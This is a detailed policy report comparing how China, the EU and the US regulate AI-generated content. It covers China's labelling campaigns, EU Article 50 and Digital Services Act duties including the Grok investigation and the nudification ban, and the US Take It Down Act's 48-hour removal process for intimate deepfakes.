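In practice, a platform that did not search would be taking a risk. In its short-video rules of May 2026, the CAC told platforms to check the tags on new videos, go back through old ones in batches and correct mistakes. In June, Zhang Xiaowen, a commentator for a state-run website, wrote in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026) that platforms had to build detection models and refuse to distribute unlabelled AI videos. The commentary differs from the national standard on the size and timing of the visible label, so it is an unreliable source for the legal text, though it may better reflect what officials now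 expect. In its September summary, the CAC likewise described larger databases of faces, voices and known violations as part of the platforms' response to its campaign.

The companies therefore seem to be under pressure to detect AI content, though the law does not clearly require it. Qian found that the official guidance on detection is vague and not binding, and that no standard in force sets how much AI content a platform must catch or how many genuine posts it may wrongly flag.

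### What the official figures count

According to Yu's article, generating services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months and supplied users with more than 1 billion files containing labels. Distribution platforms such as Douyin and Weibo put notices on more than 220 million items over the same period.

The 150 billion labelled items include text such as chatbot replies, which people may read once and never post anywhere. The 220 million notices are only about 0.15% of that total, but this doesn't necessarily mean the result is poor.

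The 1 billion files seem a better comparison, and the 220 million notices equal 22% of that number. This is not a compliance rate either, because many of the files will never have reached a social platform, others may have appeared in several posts, and some of the posts with notices came from tools outside Yu's count. The 220 million also appear to combine all three kinds of notice, so they probably include some genuine posts that a platform wrongly suspected. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that more than 2 billion AI-made audio and video clips were produced in 2025, but that figure leaves out text and pictures and includes eight months before the rules began.

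Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many AI-generated posts were on these platforms, including those without a notice, and Yu gives no estimate. The article cites a survey from the first month, in which 76.4% of internet users said they had noticed more labels and 60% found them effective as a warning. The secretariat of the committee that oversees China's cybersecurity standards ran the survey, so it had an interest in the result. The survey also could not measure how many labels were missing, because people could report only the labels they saw.

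### Penalties and campaigns

The measures set no fines, and Article 13 leaves punishment to other laws. Xiong's *The Label Mandate* puts the maximum fine at 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform. Most of the sanctions the CAC has announced are not fines. In November 2025, for example, it issued warnings and correction orders to mobile apps and had some removed from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025). Article 7 also requires app stores to check an AI app's labelling documents before listing it.

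The best-known penalties came on 28 April 2026. Reuters reported that the CAC had acted against three ByteDance services: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang, and Dreamina (Jimeng in Chinese). It summoned the companies, ordered them to correct their labelling, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, without giving details. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) adds that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI as well as the labelling measures. Neither report mentions a fine. All three services create or edit content, so the case is weak evidence of how the CAC would treat a social platform that ignored Article 6.

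The CAC holds social platforms to the rules mostly through campaigns, in which it names a problem, tells companies to clean it up and later publishes totals. The February 2026 campaign concentrated on unlabelled AI content but also covered invented stories and the impersonation of public figures, as TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) shows. Later campaigns have been broader. The first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, which began in April, dealt with unregistered models and poisoned training data as well as missing labels. Xinhua's report on that phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), gives no separate count for labels. The second phase aimed mainly at false, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The short-video totals come from Cui's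 *短视频内容标注不规范？* (2026) and cover all six tags.

| Results published | Campaign | Reported totals | Was AI labelling the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 accounts penalised; over 543,000 items removed | Yes, with fabrication and impersonation |
| 6 July 2026 | AI misuse, first phase | Over 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts dealt with; over 6 million items removed | One target among several |
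| 10 July 2026 | Short-video tags | 241,000 videos removed; 21,000 accounts dealt with; 1.275 million tags corrected or added | One tag among six |
| 2 September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | Over 5.61 million items removed; 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps dealt with | Not a main target |

The AI misuse totals are the largest, but they are the least useful for judging the labelling rules because most of the removed items may have been illegal with or without a label. On short-video platforms, companies corrected or added about five tags for every video they removed, which suggests that a missing tag usually leads to a correction. But all of Cui's examples involve staged fiction, such as actors posing as struggling delivery riders, and none involves AI. Cui also reports that the CAC had local regulators summon some smaller platforms that had not enforced the tags properly, but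 the CAC did not name them.

OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a higher figure for accounts. An AI system wrote that summary, so it deserves less weight than the CAC's own notices.

### Missing labels, label removal and complaints

Evidence from outside the government is mostly anecdotal. In early June 2026, nine months after the rules took effect and during the campaign against AI misuse, Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app also known as Rednote. A researcher from the publication ChinaTalk had found the same on Xiaohongshu in February. Neither account describes a random sample, and viewers can spot only the AI videos that look artificial. The accounts show that unlabelled AI videos are easy to find, but not how common they are among the more than 9 million posts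 Xiaohongshu receives each day.

Xiaohongshu is also one of the more active enforcers. It reported handling over a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts. Qian attributes this to the company's commercial interests, because the app depends on people feeling that they are talking to other people, and automated accounts spoil that. A platform that earns its money from traffic alone might tolerate more synthetic content. This is plausible, but nobody has published comparable figures for different platforms to test it.

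Tools for removing AI labels are easy to find. Qian found free ones on GitHub and paid services on Taobao, a shopping site that is among the platforms the CAC credits with improving their AI controls. Some AI companies offer watermark removers that also remove the visible labels those companies add. Article 10 forbids supplying such tools for malicious use, and Yu promised firm action against them. But many customers may only want a clean picture without paying for a premium account, and sellers can claim to serve those customers.

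Some people who did not use AI get the notice anyway. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that platforms have flagged text they wrote themselves, often because it followed a popular template. Digital artists have had their drawings flagged too, and some now livestream themselves at work to prove that a person made the picture. Qian argues that wrong flags push honest creators towards the evasion techniques that dishonest ones use, which makes detection even harder. Article 10 prohibits harming others through improper labelling, which might cover a careless platform, but the measures themselves contain no procedure for an artist to contest a "suspected" notice.

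## What does EU law require of platforms?

The EU's Digital Services Act sets some requirements for how platforms handle AI content, but they apply mostly to the largest platforms and are much looser than China's. Chinese law requires a platform to check the metadata of every upload and label the AI content it finds, and EU law has no equivalent rule. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them, but not to platforms that only host the output.

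### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) requires providers to embed a mark in the images, video, audio and text that their systems generate, and to give people a way to detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, treat these as two separate duties, so a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark has met only one of them.

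Marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. "Robust" means that detection still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. The Commission accepts metadata on its own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. Most providers will therefore need a more robust method, such as a watermark. China made watermarks optional to spare smaller companies, whereas the Commission says that feasibility can take costs into account but does not depend on one provider's resources.

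The Commission also wants providers to use publicly available, standard detection tools that anyone can build into their software. No such standard exists yet for watermarks, so for now a provider may use its own detector if it works with other companies' systems. Standard tools could eventually let platforms read each other's watermarks, which they cannot do now.

Providers do not have to mark standard edits, such as spelling corrections or red-eye removal, or other changes that do not alter the substance of the original. The Commission also excludes source code, very short texts and some internal industrial output. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

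Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label when they first encounter the content, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's embedded mark. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include fact-checking.

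These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add marks, but deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes. Deepfakes made before August do not need labels. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

### How much AI makes a deepfake?

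The AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers only content that resembles "existing" people, things or events. If "existing" is read literally, a realistic video of an invented politician would need no label.

The European Commission reads "existing" more broadly, to include anything that "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is still outside the definition. The Commission reasons that a plausible invention can deceive people as easily as a fake of someone real. This reading is sensible as policy, but it makes the word "existing" almost redundant, and a company facing a fine could reasonably argue that legislators chose the word for a purpose. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

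The test is how the content would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children or older people if they are likely to see it, whether or not the deployer intended to deceive anyone. In the Commission's advertising examples, an AI image that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake, but a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape does not, as long as the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the car.

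A related problem is how much AI can edit a genuine photograph before the rules apply. The Commission asks whether the edit changes the picture's meaning and sets no percentage. That test seems hard for software to apply. Removing a passer-by from the background may be a minor edit, but removing a person in a way that changes what the picture shows requires a mark. The same eraser tool can make both edits, and the company that makes the tool usually cannot tell which one a user has made.

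It is safest for a provider to mark every edit, but platforms would then receive marks on huge numbers of harmless photographs. Meta already puts the notice for AI-modified images in a menu, partly to avoid labelling all such photographs prominently. A deployer probably could not rely on such a notice for a deepfake under Article 50(4), because the Commission says information hidden under layers of menus is not clear enough. The photograph of a mayor with an AI-generated envelope of cash would need an embedded mark and, if a deployer made it, a visible label as well.

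### Why platforms and private users fall outside Article 50

According to paragraph 16 of the European Commission's guidelines, hosting services, including online platforms, that only spread content made by others "are not deployers within the meaning of the AI Act". They are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and labels and to help people recognise AI content, and paragraph 98 repeats the encouragement for embedded marks. A platform that strips the metadata from every upload is therefore ignoring the Commission's advice but not breaking the AI Act.

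Article 50 also does not cover most people who post deepfakes for their own purposes. Paragraph 19 includes among its examples of exempt private use using an AI system in a personal capacity "to generate deep fakes disseminated on social media". The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an organisation. An influencer with sponsors would therefore have to label a deepfake, but a hobbyist with as many followers would not.

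Reposting creates another gap, because a deployer is someone who uses an AI system, and sharing a finished video does not count as using one. Paragraph 17 mentions a broadcaster that shows a deepfake made by a private person. Other rules may require the broadcaster to label it, but the AI Act does not. A private person could therefore make a deepfake, a television channel could show it and a platform could spread it without any of them having a duty under Article 50 to tell viewers it was fake.

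Platforms have duties under Article 50 when they do more than host content. A platform that offers its own image generator is a provider and must mark the output. A platform that uses AI to make its own advertisements is a deployer.

The Digital Services Act partly explains the gap, because it already covered platforms when legislators passed the AI Act. According to the AI Act's preamble, its transparency rules help very large online platforms meet their existing duties. The AI provider marks the content, and the platform has a legal reason to look for the mark because it must control the risks on its service. This works only if the mark survives until upload and the Digital Services Act gives platforms a strong enough reason to read it.

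### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their services create, at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make realistic fakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to flag them.

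Point (k) is broader than the AI Act in one respect. As the European Commission points out, it covers misleading images, audio and video made with any tool, so it would include a fake made by hand in ordinary editing software. It also applies to the platform that spreads the content. But a company can choose other measures instead of labelling, so a low labelling rate is evidence that a platform is managing its risks badly and is not a breach in itself.

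The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections are more specific. They recommend that very large platforms clearly label deepfakes and adapt their terms to deal with generative AI. The guidelines are not binding and cover only risks to elections, but the Commission expects a platform that departs from them to show that its own measures work equally well.

Smaller platforms also have duties under Article 16, which requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content and to handle those reports in a timely, diligent and objective way. It does not set a deadline in hours. The platform must judge whether a post is lawful regardless of whether it carries a label.

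Article 14 requires platforms to explain their content rules in their terms and to apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately. This can make a voluntary policy enforceable by a regulator. YouTube and TikTok require creators to disclose realistic AI content, so they have a legal duty to apply that rule with reasonable care. X does not explicitly require disclosure, so it has less to enforce. A platform can therefore reduce its obligations under Article 14 by setting fewer rules, but a very large platform would still have to explain under Article 35 how it was controlling the risk.

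| Rule | Who it applies to | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers, including platforms with their own AI generators | Embedded marks and a way to detect them | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Visible labels on deepfakes and some text | Yes |
| Article 50 guidelines, paragraphs 16 and 98 | Platforms that host others' content | Preserving marks and helping viewers recognise AI content | No, only encouraged |
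| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large online platforms | Assessing and reducing risks | Yes, but labelling is one option among several |
| 2024 election guidelines | Very large online platforms | Clear labels on deepfakes, among other measures | No, but the platform should show that any alternative works as well |
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | All hosting services | Handling complaints about illegal content | Yes, with no fixed deadline |
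| Digital Services Act, Article 14 | All platforms | Applying their own terms diligently | Yes, but the platform largely chooses the terms |

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out practical steps for applying Article 50. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Section 1 covers marking and detection by providers, and Section 2 covers labelling by deployers, who are offered an optional EU icon.

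Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, and regulators will focus on whether they follow it. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods meet the law. The Commission suggests comparing those methods with the Code's measures point by point, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

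About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, including some that signed both. Many are small firms, and the Section 2 signatories include many advertising agencies and several Greek and Baltic news sites.

Google (which owns YouTube), Meta (Instagram), Microsoft (LinkedIn) and OpenAI signed only Section 1. TikTok, X, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok), Snap and Pinterest are not on the November list under either section. Staying out does not necessarily break any rule, but those with their own AI generators must still comply with Article 50(2) and will have to prove it another way.

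The signatures are very weak evidence of how platforms treat their users' posts. By signing Section 1, Meta made commitments about the output of its own AI tools. Section 2, which it did not sign, would have covered only the deepfakes and texts that Meta itself produced as a deployer. The Code has no section for companies that host other people's content, because Article 50 gives them no duty as hosts.

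### The investigation of X over Grok

The Commission's investigation of X will test how much the risk duties can achieve. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress women and children. Drawing on research by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 at least. X could hardly claim to be a mere host, because its own service included the tool that made the images.

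In formal proceedings opened in January 2026, the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. It can therefore look at the design of the service without having to establish X's liability for each image.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three published risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems", and Vergnolle argues that Grok falls under one or the other in all three forms available to X's users. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could keep a dangerous feature out of its risk assessment by presenting it as a separate product. Vergnolle's article is an opinion piece, but anyone can check what X's reports leave out. The argument about scope also seems strong, because Grok answered requests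 and published images inside X.

On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle was still describing the investigation as open, and an earlier case suggests that it could take a long time. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million in late 2025, was also against X and followed a two-year investigation. If the Grok investigation took as long, a decision would come in early 2028. The earlier case concerned X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the company, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

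### The ban on nudification tools

Legislators acted faster than investigators. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), too late to cover what Grok did the previous winter.

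A provider can break the ban by offering a system intended for making such material. It can also break the ban by offering a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification. This could include a chatbot like Grok, even if its maker never advertised it for undressing people. The ban also applies to deployers who use a system to make such material. The ban on intimate images does not cover edits that neither expose more of the person's body nor change the nature of the sexual activity shown.

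Before legislators settled the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could be too broad, particularly for open-source AI. The group, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when other people misuse or break into their systems. The final wording addresses much of this concern by allowing for reasonable safeguards and significant modifications, but it leaves open which modifications count as significant. If a user can disable a model's safety filter by deleting one line of code, a regulator might well decide that the filter was not a reasonable safeguard.

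The maximum fine for breaking the ban on AI nudification tools is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking Article 50. Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research, and a count on the first day shows little about how the ban will work over time. A shortage of regulators may slow enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

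The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act for AI systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission could therefore act against a future version of Grok on X under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

The ban targets the tools, but the Commission has also sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta, which help people find them. According to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026), it wants to know how the companies assess the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. These questions closely match the risks listed in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. A request for information is only an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

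### Posts A and B in the EU

The provider of the tool behind Post A had to mark the fake bribe video in a way that would survive common alterations. If the mark was only metadata, the provider probably did not comply. If it was a good watermark that the screen recording destroyed, the provider may have complied, because the law requires only what is technically feasible. Article 50 does not require the uploader, who acted privately, or the platform to label the video for viewers.

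If the mayor's opponents had instead made the video for their campaign, they would be deployers and could be fined for leaving out the label. They could not easily claim the lighter rule for satire, which applies only when the audience can plainly see that the work is satirical.

On a very large platform, Post A also falls under the risk duties, and during an election campaign the Commission would expect the platform to have a system for labelling such videos. If its terms require creators to disclose realistic AI content, the platform must apply that rule diligently once it learns of the video. The mayor can also report the video as defamatory under Article 16, but the platform would then have to judge it under national law. On a small platform with no rule about AI, that complaint may be the mayor's only option.

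A label does not help the person in Post B, whose best remedy is again a complaint. The European Commission gives non-consensual intimate images as an example of content that criminal law may prohibit even if it is labelled. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, so the details still vary between countries. Once a clear complaint has made a platform aware of an illegal image, the platform must act quickly or lose its protection from liability, but EU law sets no fixed deadline for this like the American 48 hours.

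The new ban could put the tool that made Post B out of business, which would prevent some future images. It probably does not apply to the person who used the tool, because the ban on use covers deployers, and the AI Act does not treat someone acting in a purely personal capacity as a deployer. Punishing that person is a matter for national criminal law, and removing the image is still up to the platform.

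## How does the US Take It Down Act get intimate deepfakes removed?

Under the Take It Down Act, a platform must remove the intimate image in Post B within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from the person shown. EU law sets no fixed deadline. The Take It Down Act covers real photographs as well as deepfakes, so the platform does not have to work out whether AI made the image.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes and requires platforms to remove them. The criminal ban has applied since President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and the removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026.

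### What the criminal ban covers

The ban covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", the Act's term for intimate images that are made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute, which broadly covers nudity and sexual acts.

If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. They must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. If it shows a minor, they must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to extort or intimidate someone is a separate offence, punishable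 by up to 18 months in prison if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor.

Prosecutors have already used the ban. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Orrick, mentions two arrests by federal authorities in New York. Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act allows at most two years in prison per offence against an adult and three per offence against a minor, so other charges or multiple counts must account for most of that sentence.

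### Which platforms must remove images

The removal duty applies to websites, apps and other online services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content. It also applies to services that publish or host non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. The Act sets no minimum size, so a forum with a few hundred members has the same duty as Instagram. The FTC can also enforce the duty against nonprofits.

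The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and services that consist mainly of material chosen by the operator, where any comments or chat are incidental. *Hey Platforms*, a Techdirt article by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, gives Techdirt itself as an example of the last group, because it publishes articles and lets readers comment on them. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan think the test applies to each service separately, so a company in another line of business could have to comply because of a forum it runs on the side.

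The removal duty is broader than the criminal ban in one respect, because a victim does not have to show that anyone intended or suffered harm.

| | Criminal ban | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey it? | Anyone who publishes an image | Covered platforms |
| Does harm or intent matter? | Yes | No |
| Is there an exception for matters of public concern? | Yes, if the person shown is an adult | No |
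| Who enforces it? | Federal prosecutors | The FTC |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor | $53,088 per violation |

### What a request must contain

The text that the U.S. Congress passed requires a written request with four items:

1. the signature, on paper or electronic, of the person shown or of someone authorised to act for them
2. enough information for the platform to identify and find the image
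3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform check this
4. contact details.

The list does not include proof of identity or a sworn statement, which spares victims some paperwork but also makes false requests easier. The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, so a request without a usable link may not trigger the deadline.

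Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". Orrick points out that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable. On a strict reading, "identical" excludes cropped or mirrored versions, so each would need a new request. Orrick advises companies to consider hash matching that recognises altered copies, which would help victims but may be more than the Act requires.

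The Act also does not clearly require platforms to stop someone from uploading a removed image again. The FTC only asks companies to "consider" using hashes for that purpose.

A platform that removes an image in good faith because it appears unlawful from the circumstances is not liable, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act does not similarly protect a platform that refuses a request in good faith. Critics such as Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, regard the law as a tool of censorship. However, the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a company that rejects an obviously mistaken request should have a defence.

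The removal section leaves enforcement to the FTC and gives victims no right to sue the platform. It also does not define what counts as one violation. If the FTC counted each ignored request as a separate violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million.

### Post B from complaint to removal

Suppose a friend tells the person shown in Post B that the image is on a large social network. The friend needs authorisation to file the removal request, but the person shown can file it themselves. Under the FTC's guidance, they do not need an account on the platform. They open the request form, paste in the link, state that they did not consent, sign and leave an email address.

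The platform checks that the request is complete and that the image is intimate, and then has to remove the image and look for copies. The FTC also wants the platform to explain any refusal and to give each request a number so that everyone involved can refer to the same image.

If the platform does not act within two days, the person can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. According to the FTC, the person fills in a form with the platform's name, where the image appears and what happened when they tried to get it taken down. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. The report may help the FTC build a case, but it does not itself remove the post.

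A request applies only to the platform that receives it. If the image is also on a forum and a file-sharing site, the person has to send two more requests, and each company has 48 hours from when it receives its request.

The mayor in Post A cannot use this process, because a video of someone taking a bribe is not an intimate image. The mayor would have to rely on the platform's own rules, state law or a defamation claim against the uploader. The removal duty has no exception for politicians, so it would cover a realistic fake showing the mayor naked.

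### Finding the request form

Indicator checked the reporting options of 16 apps and websites three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the Act's deadline, it had found a way to report intimate deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. It is debatable whether an app store is mainly a forum for users' content, so the lack of a reporting option may not break the law, although the FTC had written to Apple about the Act.

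Some of the forms were much easier to find than others. X's reporting menu had an option named after the Act. YouTube had a dedicated form, but Indicator could not find it from within the app. Bluesky listed deepfakes under "Adult content", and Snap's menus covered leaked nudes but did not mention deepfakes. The person in an intimate deepfake may never have used the platform where it appears, yet on five of the 16 services Indicator found no form that worked without an account. Two of those five companies said they would provide one from 19 May.

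Victims may also struggle to find the forms through a search engine. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, that found advertisements for paid services can push the official forms down the search results. Some of these paid services may not help victims. In October the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" scheme, alleging that it had misled victims of sexual blackmail into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the business.

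The request page can be as simple as Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, which does little more than list the four items and explain what happens next. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, notes that some of the FTC's advice, including to provide request numbers and explain refusals, goes beyond the text of the Act. A platform that does neither has not necessarily broken the law, but it may find it harder to prove that it answered in time.

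### StopNCII and shared fingerprints

StopNCII, a free service run by the Revenge Porn Helpline, lets a victim alert several platforms at once. As the FTC explains, the victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, and the service sends only the image's digital fingerprint to participating platforms, which can then block matching uploads.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a similar service, *Take It Down*, for images taken before the person turned 18. Despite its name, the service is separate from the Act and older than it.

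Under the Act, victims can request removal only once an image is on the platform. If they have a copy, they can send StopNCII a fingerprint of it earlier, as soon as someone threatens to publish it. Such threats are common. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) reported in November that recent changes by technology companies had not stopped a surge in the sexual blackmail of teenagers.

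The service is less useful to someone who knows of a deepfake but has no copy of it. The Act does not require platforms to join, although the FTC encourages companies to share hashes of the images they have removed.

### Encrypted messages and small forums

The FTC counts messaging services among the covered platforms, and the Act has no exemption for encrypted ones. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, so the company cannot inspect a reported image on its own servers or search other conversations for copies. Someone in the conversation could forward the image to the company, but the victim is often not part of the conversation.

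Indicator notes that many intimate deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that victims cannot see. A victim who cannot say where an image is will struggle to make a valid request. It is also unclear whether sending an image to a few people in a private chat counts as publishing it on the platform. The duty to find copies covers only "known" ones, so a company that cannot read its users' messages could argue that it knows of none.

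Small forums can see their users' posts, but they may not have staff to answer complaints. A volunteer who runs a hobby forum has the same 48-hour deadline as Meta, including on weekends. Pfefferkorn points out that nearly every platform already had a removal process for copyright complaints, which many could adapt. That should be enough for an occasional request, but searching thousands of old posts for copies is harder without matching software.

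### What the FTC has done so far

Biometric Update reported in May 2025 that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the head of a congressional subcommittee agreed that the agency would need more staff and resources to enforce the Act. The FTC's budget for that year was flat at $425.7 million.

In the week before the deadline, Ferguson wrote to at least 15 companies to remind them of their duties. According to the FTC, they included Meta, TikTok, X and other social media companies, as well as Apple, Microsoft and the dating companies Bumble and Match Group. The complaint portal opened on 19 May.

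On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen sites that offer nudification tools. It did not name them in its announcement. In the letters, the FTC (2026) said it had reason to believe each site was a covered platform without the required removal process. It asked for a reply within 48 hours but made no formal finding of a violation.

The letters were only about the missing removal process, because the Act does not ban tools for making intimate deepfakes. A nudification site could in theory add a removal request form, comply with every request and keep producing images. The EU's new ban is meant to prevent that production.

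As of early December 2026, more than six months after enforcement began, the FTC had not announced a case against a platform under the Act, published complaint figures or named a platform under investigation. Some investigations may be under way, since the FTC usually keeps them confidential. Its public work on the Act since May has mostly been advice. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for victims whose images were not removed within 48 hours, and it scheduled an information event for librarians in December.

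Until the FTC brings a case, companies can only guess how it will count violations or how hard they must look for copies. Pfefferkorn told Indicator she expected uneven enforcement, with platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, facing few consequences. The FTC has not penalised any platform, so her prediction can't be tested yet.

### Do complaints work?

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes the most direct test of complaints. The experiment took place before the Act existed, although the University of Michigan School of Information gives October 2026 as the paper's formal publication date. Researchers led by Qiwei Li of the University of Michigan used AI to make realistic nude images of people who do not exist and posted 50 of them on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. Within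 three weeks, X had removed all 25 images in the copyright group and none of the others, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024).

The type of complaint almost certainly explains the difference. A platform that ignores copyright notices can lose its protection against infringement claims, and those claims may be ruinous. No federal law required X to act on the other 25 reports. The experiment covered only one platform and involved no real victims, but it suggests that platforms respond more reliably to legal risk than to their own policies. The Act should therefore help, as long as platforms believe the FTC will enforce it. Unlike copyright owners, who can sue for themselves, victims of intimate deepfakes depend on the FTC to act against a platform.

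Copyright is a poor alternative for the person shown in Post B because they did not make the image and probably own no rights in it, unless perhaps the maker altered one of their selfies.

Interviews with victims help explain why complaints fail. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people whose intimate images others had shared or threatened to share. The study found the reporting systems hostile, opaque and ineffective. Forms often forced complicated abuse into narrow categories, and platforms responded inconsistently. The sample is too small to show how often complaints fail, and all the interviews took place before the removal duty began. But menus like those on Bluesky and Snap suggest that victims still have trouble finding a category that fits.

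No one seems to have published a test of removals since May 2026. Indicator looked for forms but did not measure whether platforms took images down. Repeating the X experiment under the Act would be difficult because a valid request must come from a real person shown in the image or their representative. Researchers would need volunteers willing to have fake nude images of themselves posted online.

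Platforms could supply some of the missing evidence, but the Act does not require them to publish figures. Pfefferkorn has urged them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how long removals take.

### Images and sites that the Act misses

Some harmful images fall outside the Act's definition of intimate. Pfefferkorn notes that it excludes pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie, including many of the images that Grok made at the start of 2026. A platform may still remove them under its own rules. Pfefferkorn also warns that victims may not be able to keep up with AI tools that quickly produce many different images of the same person, because each new image needs its own request.

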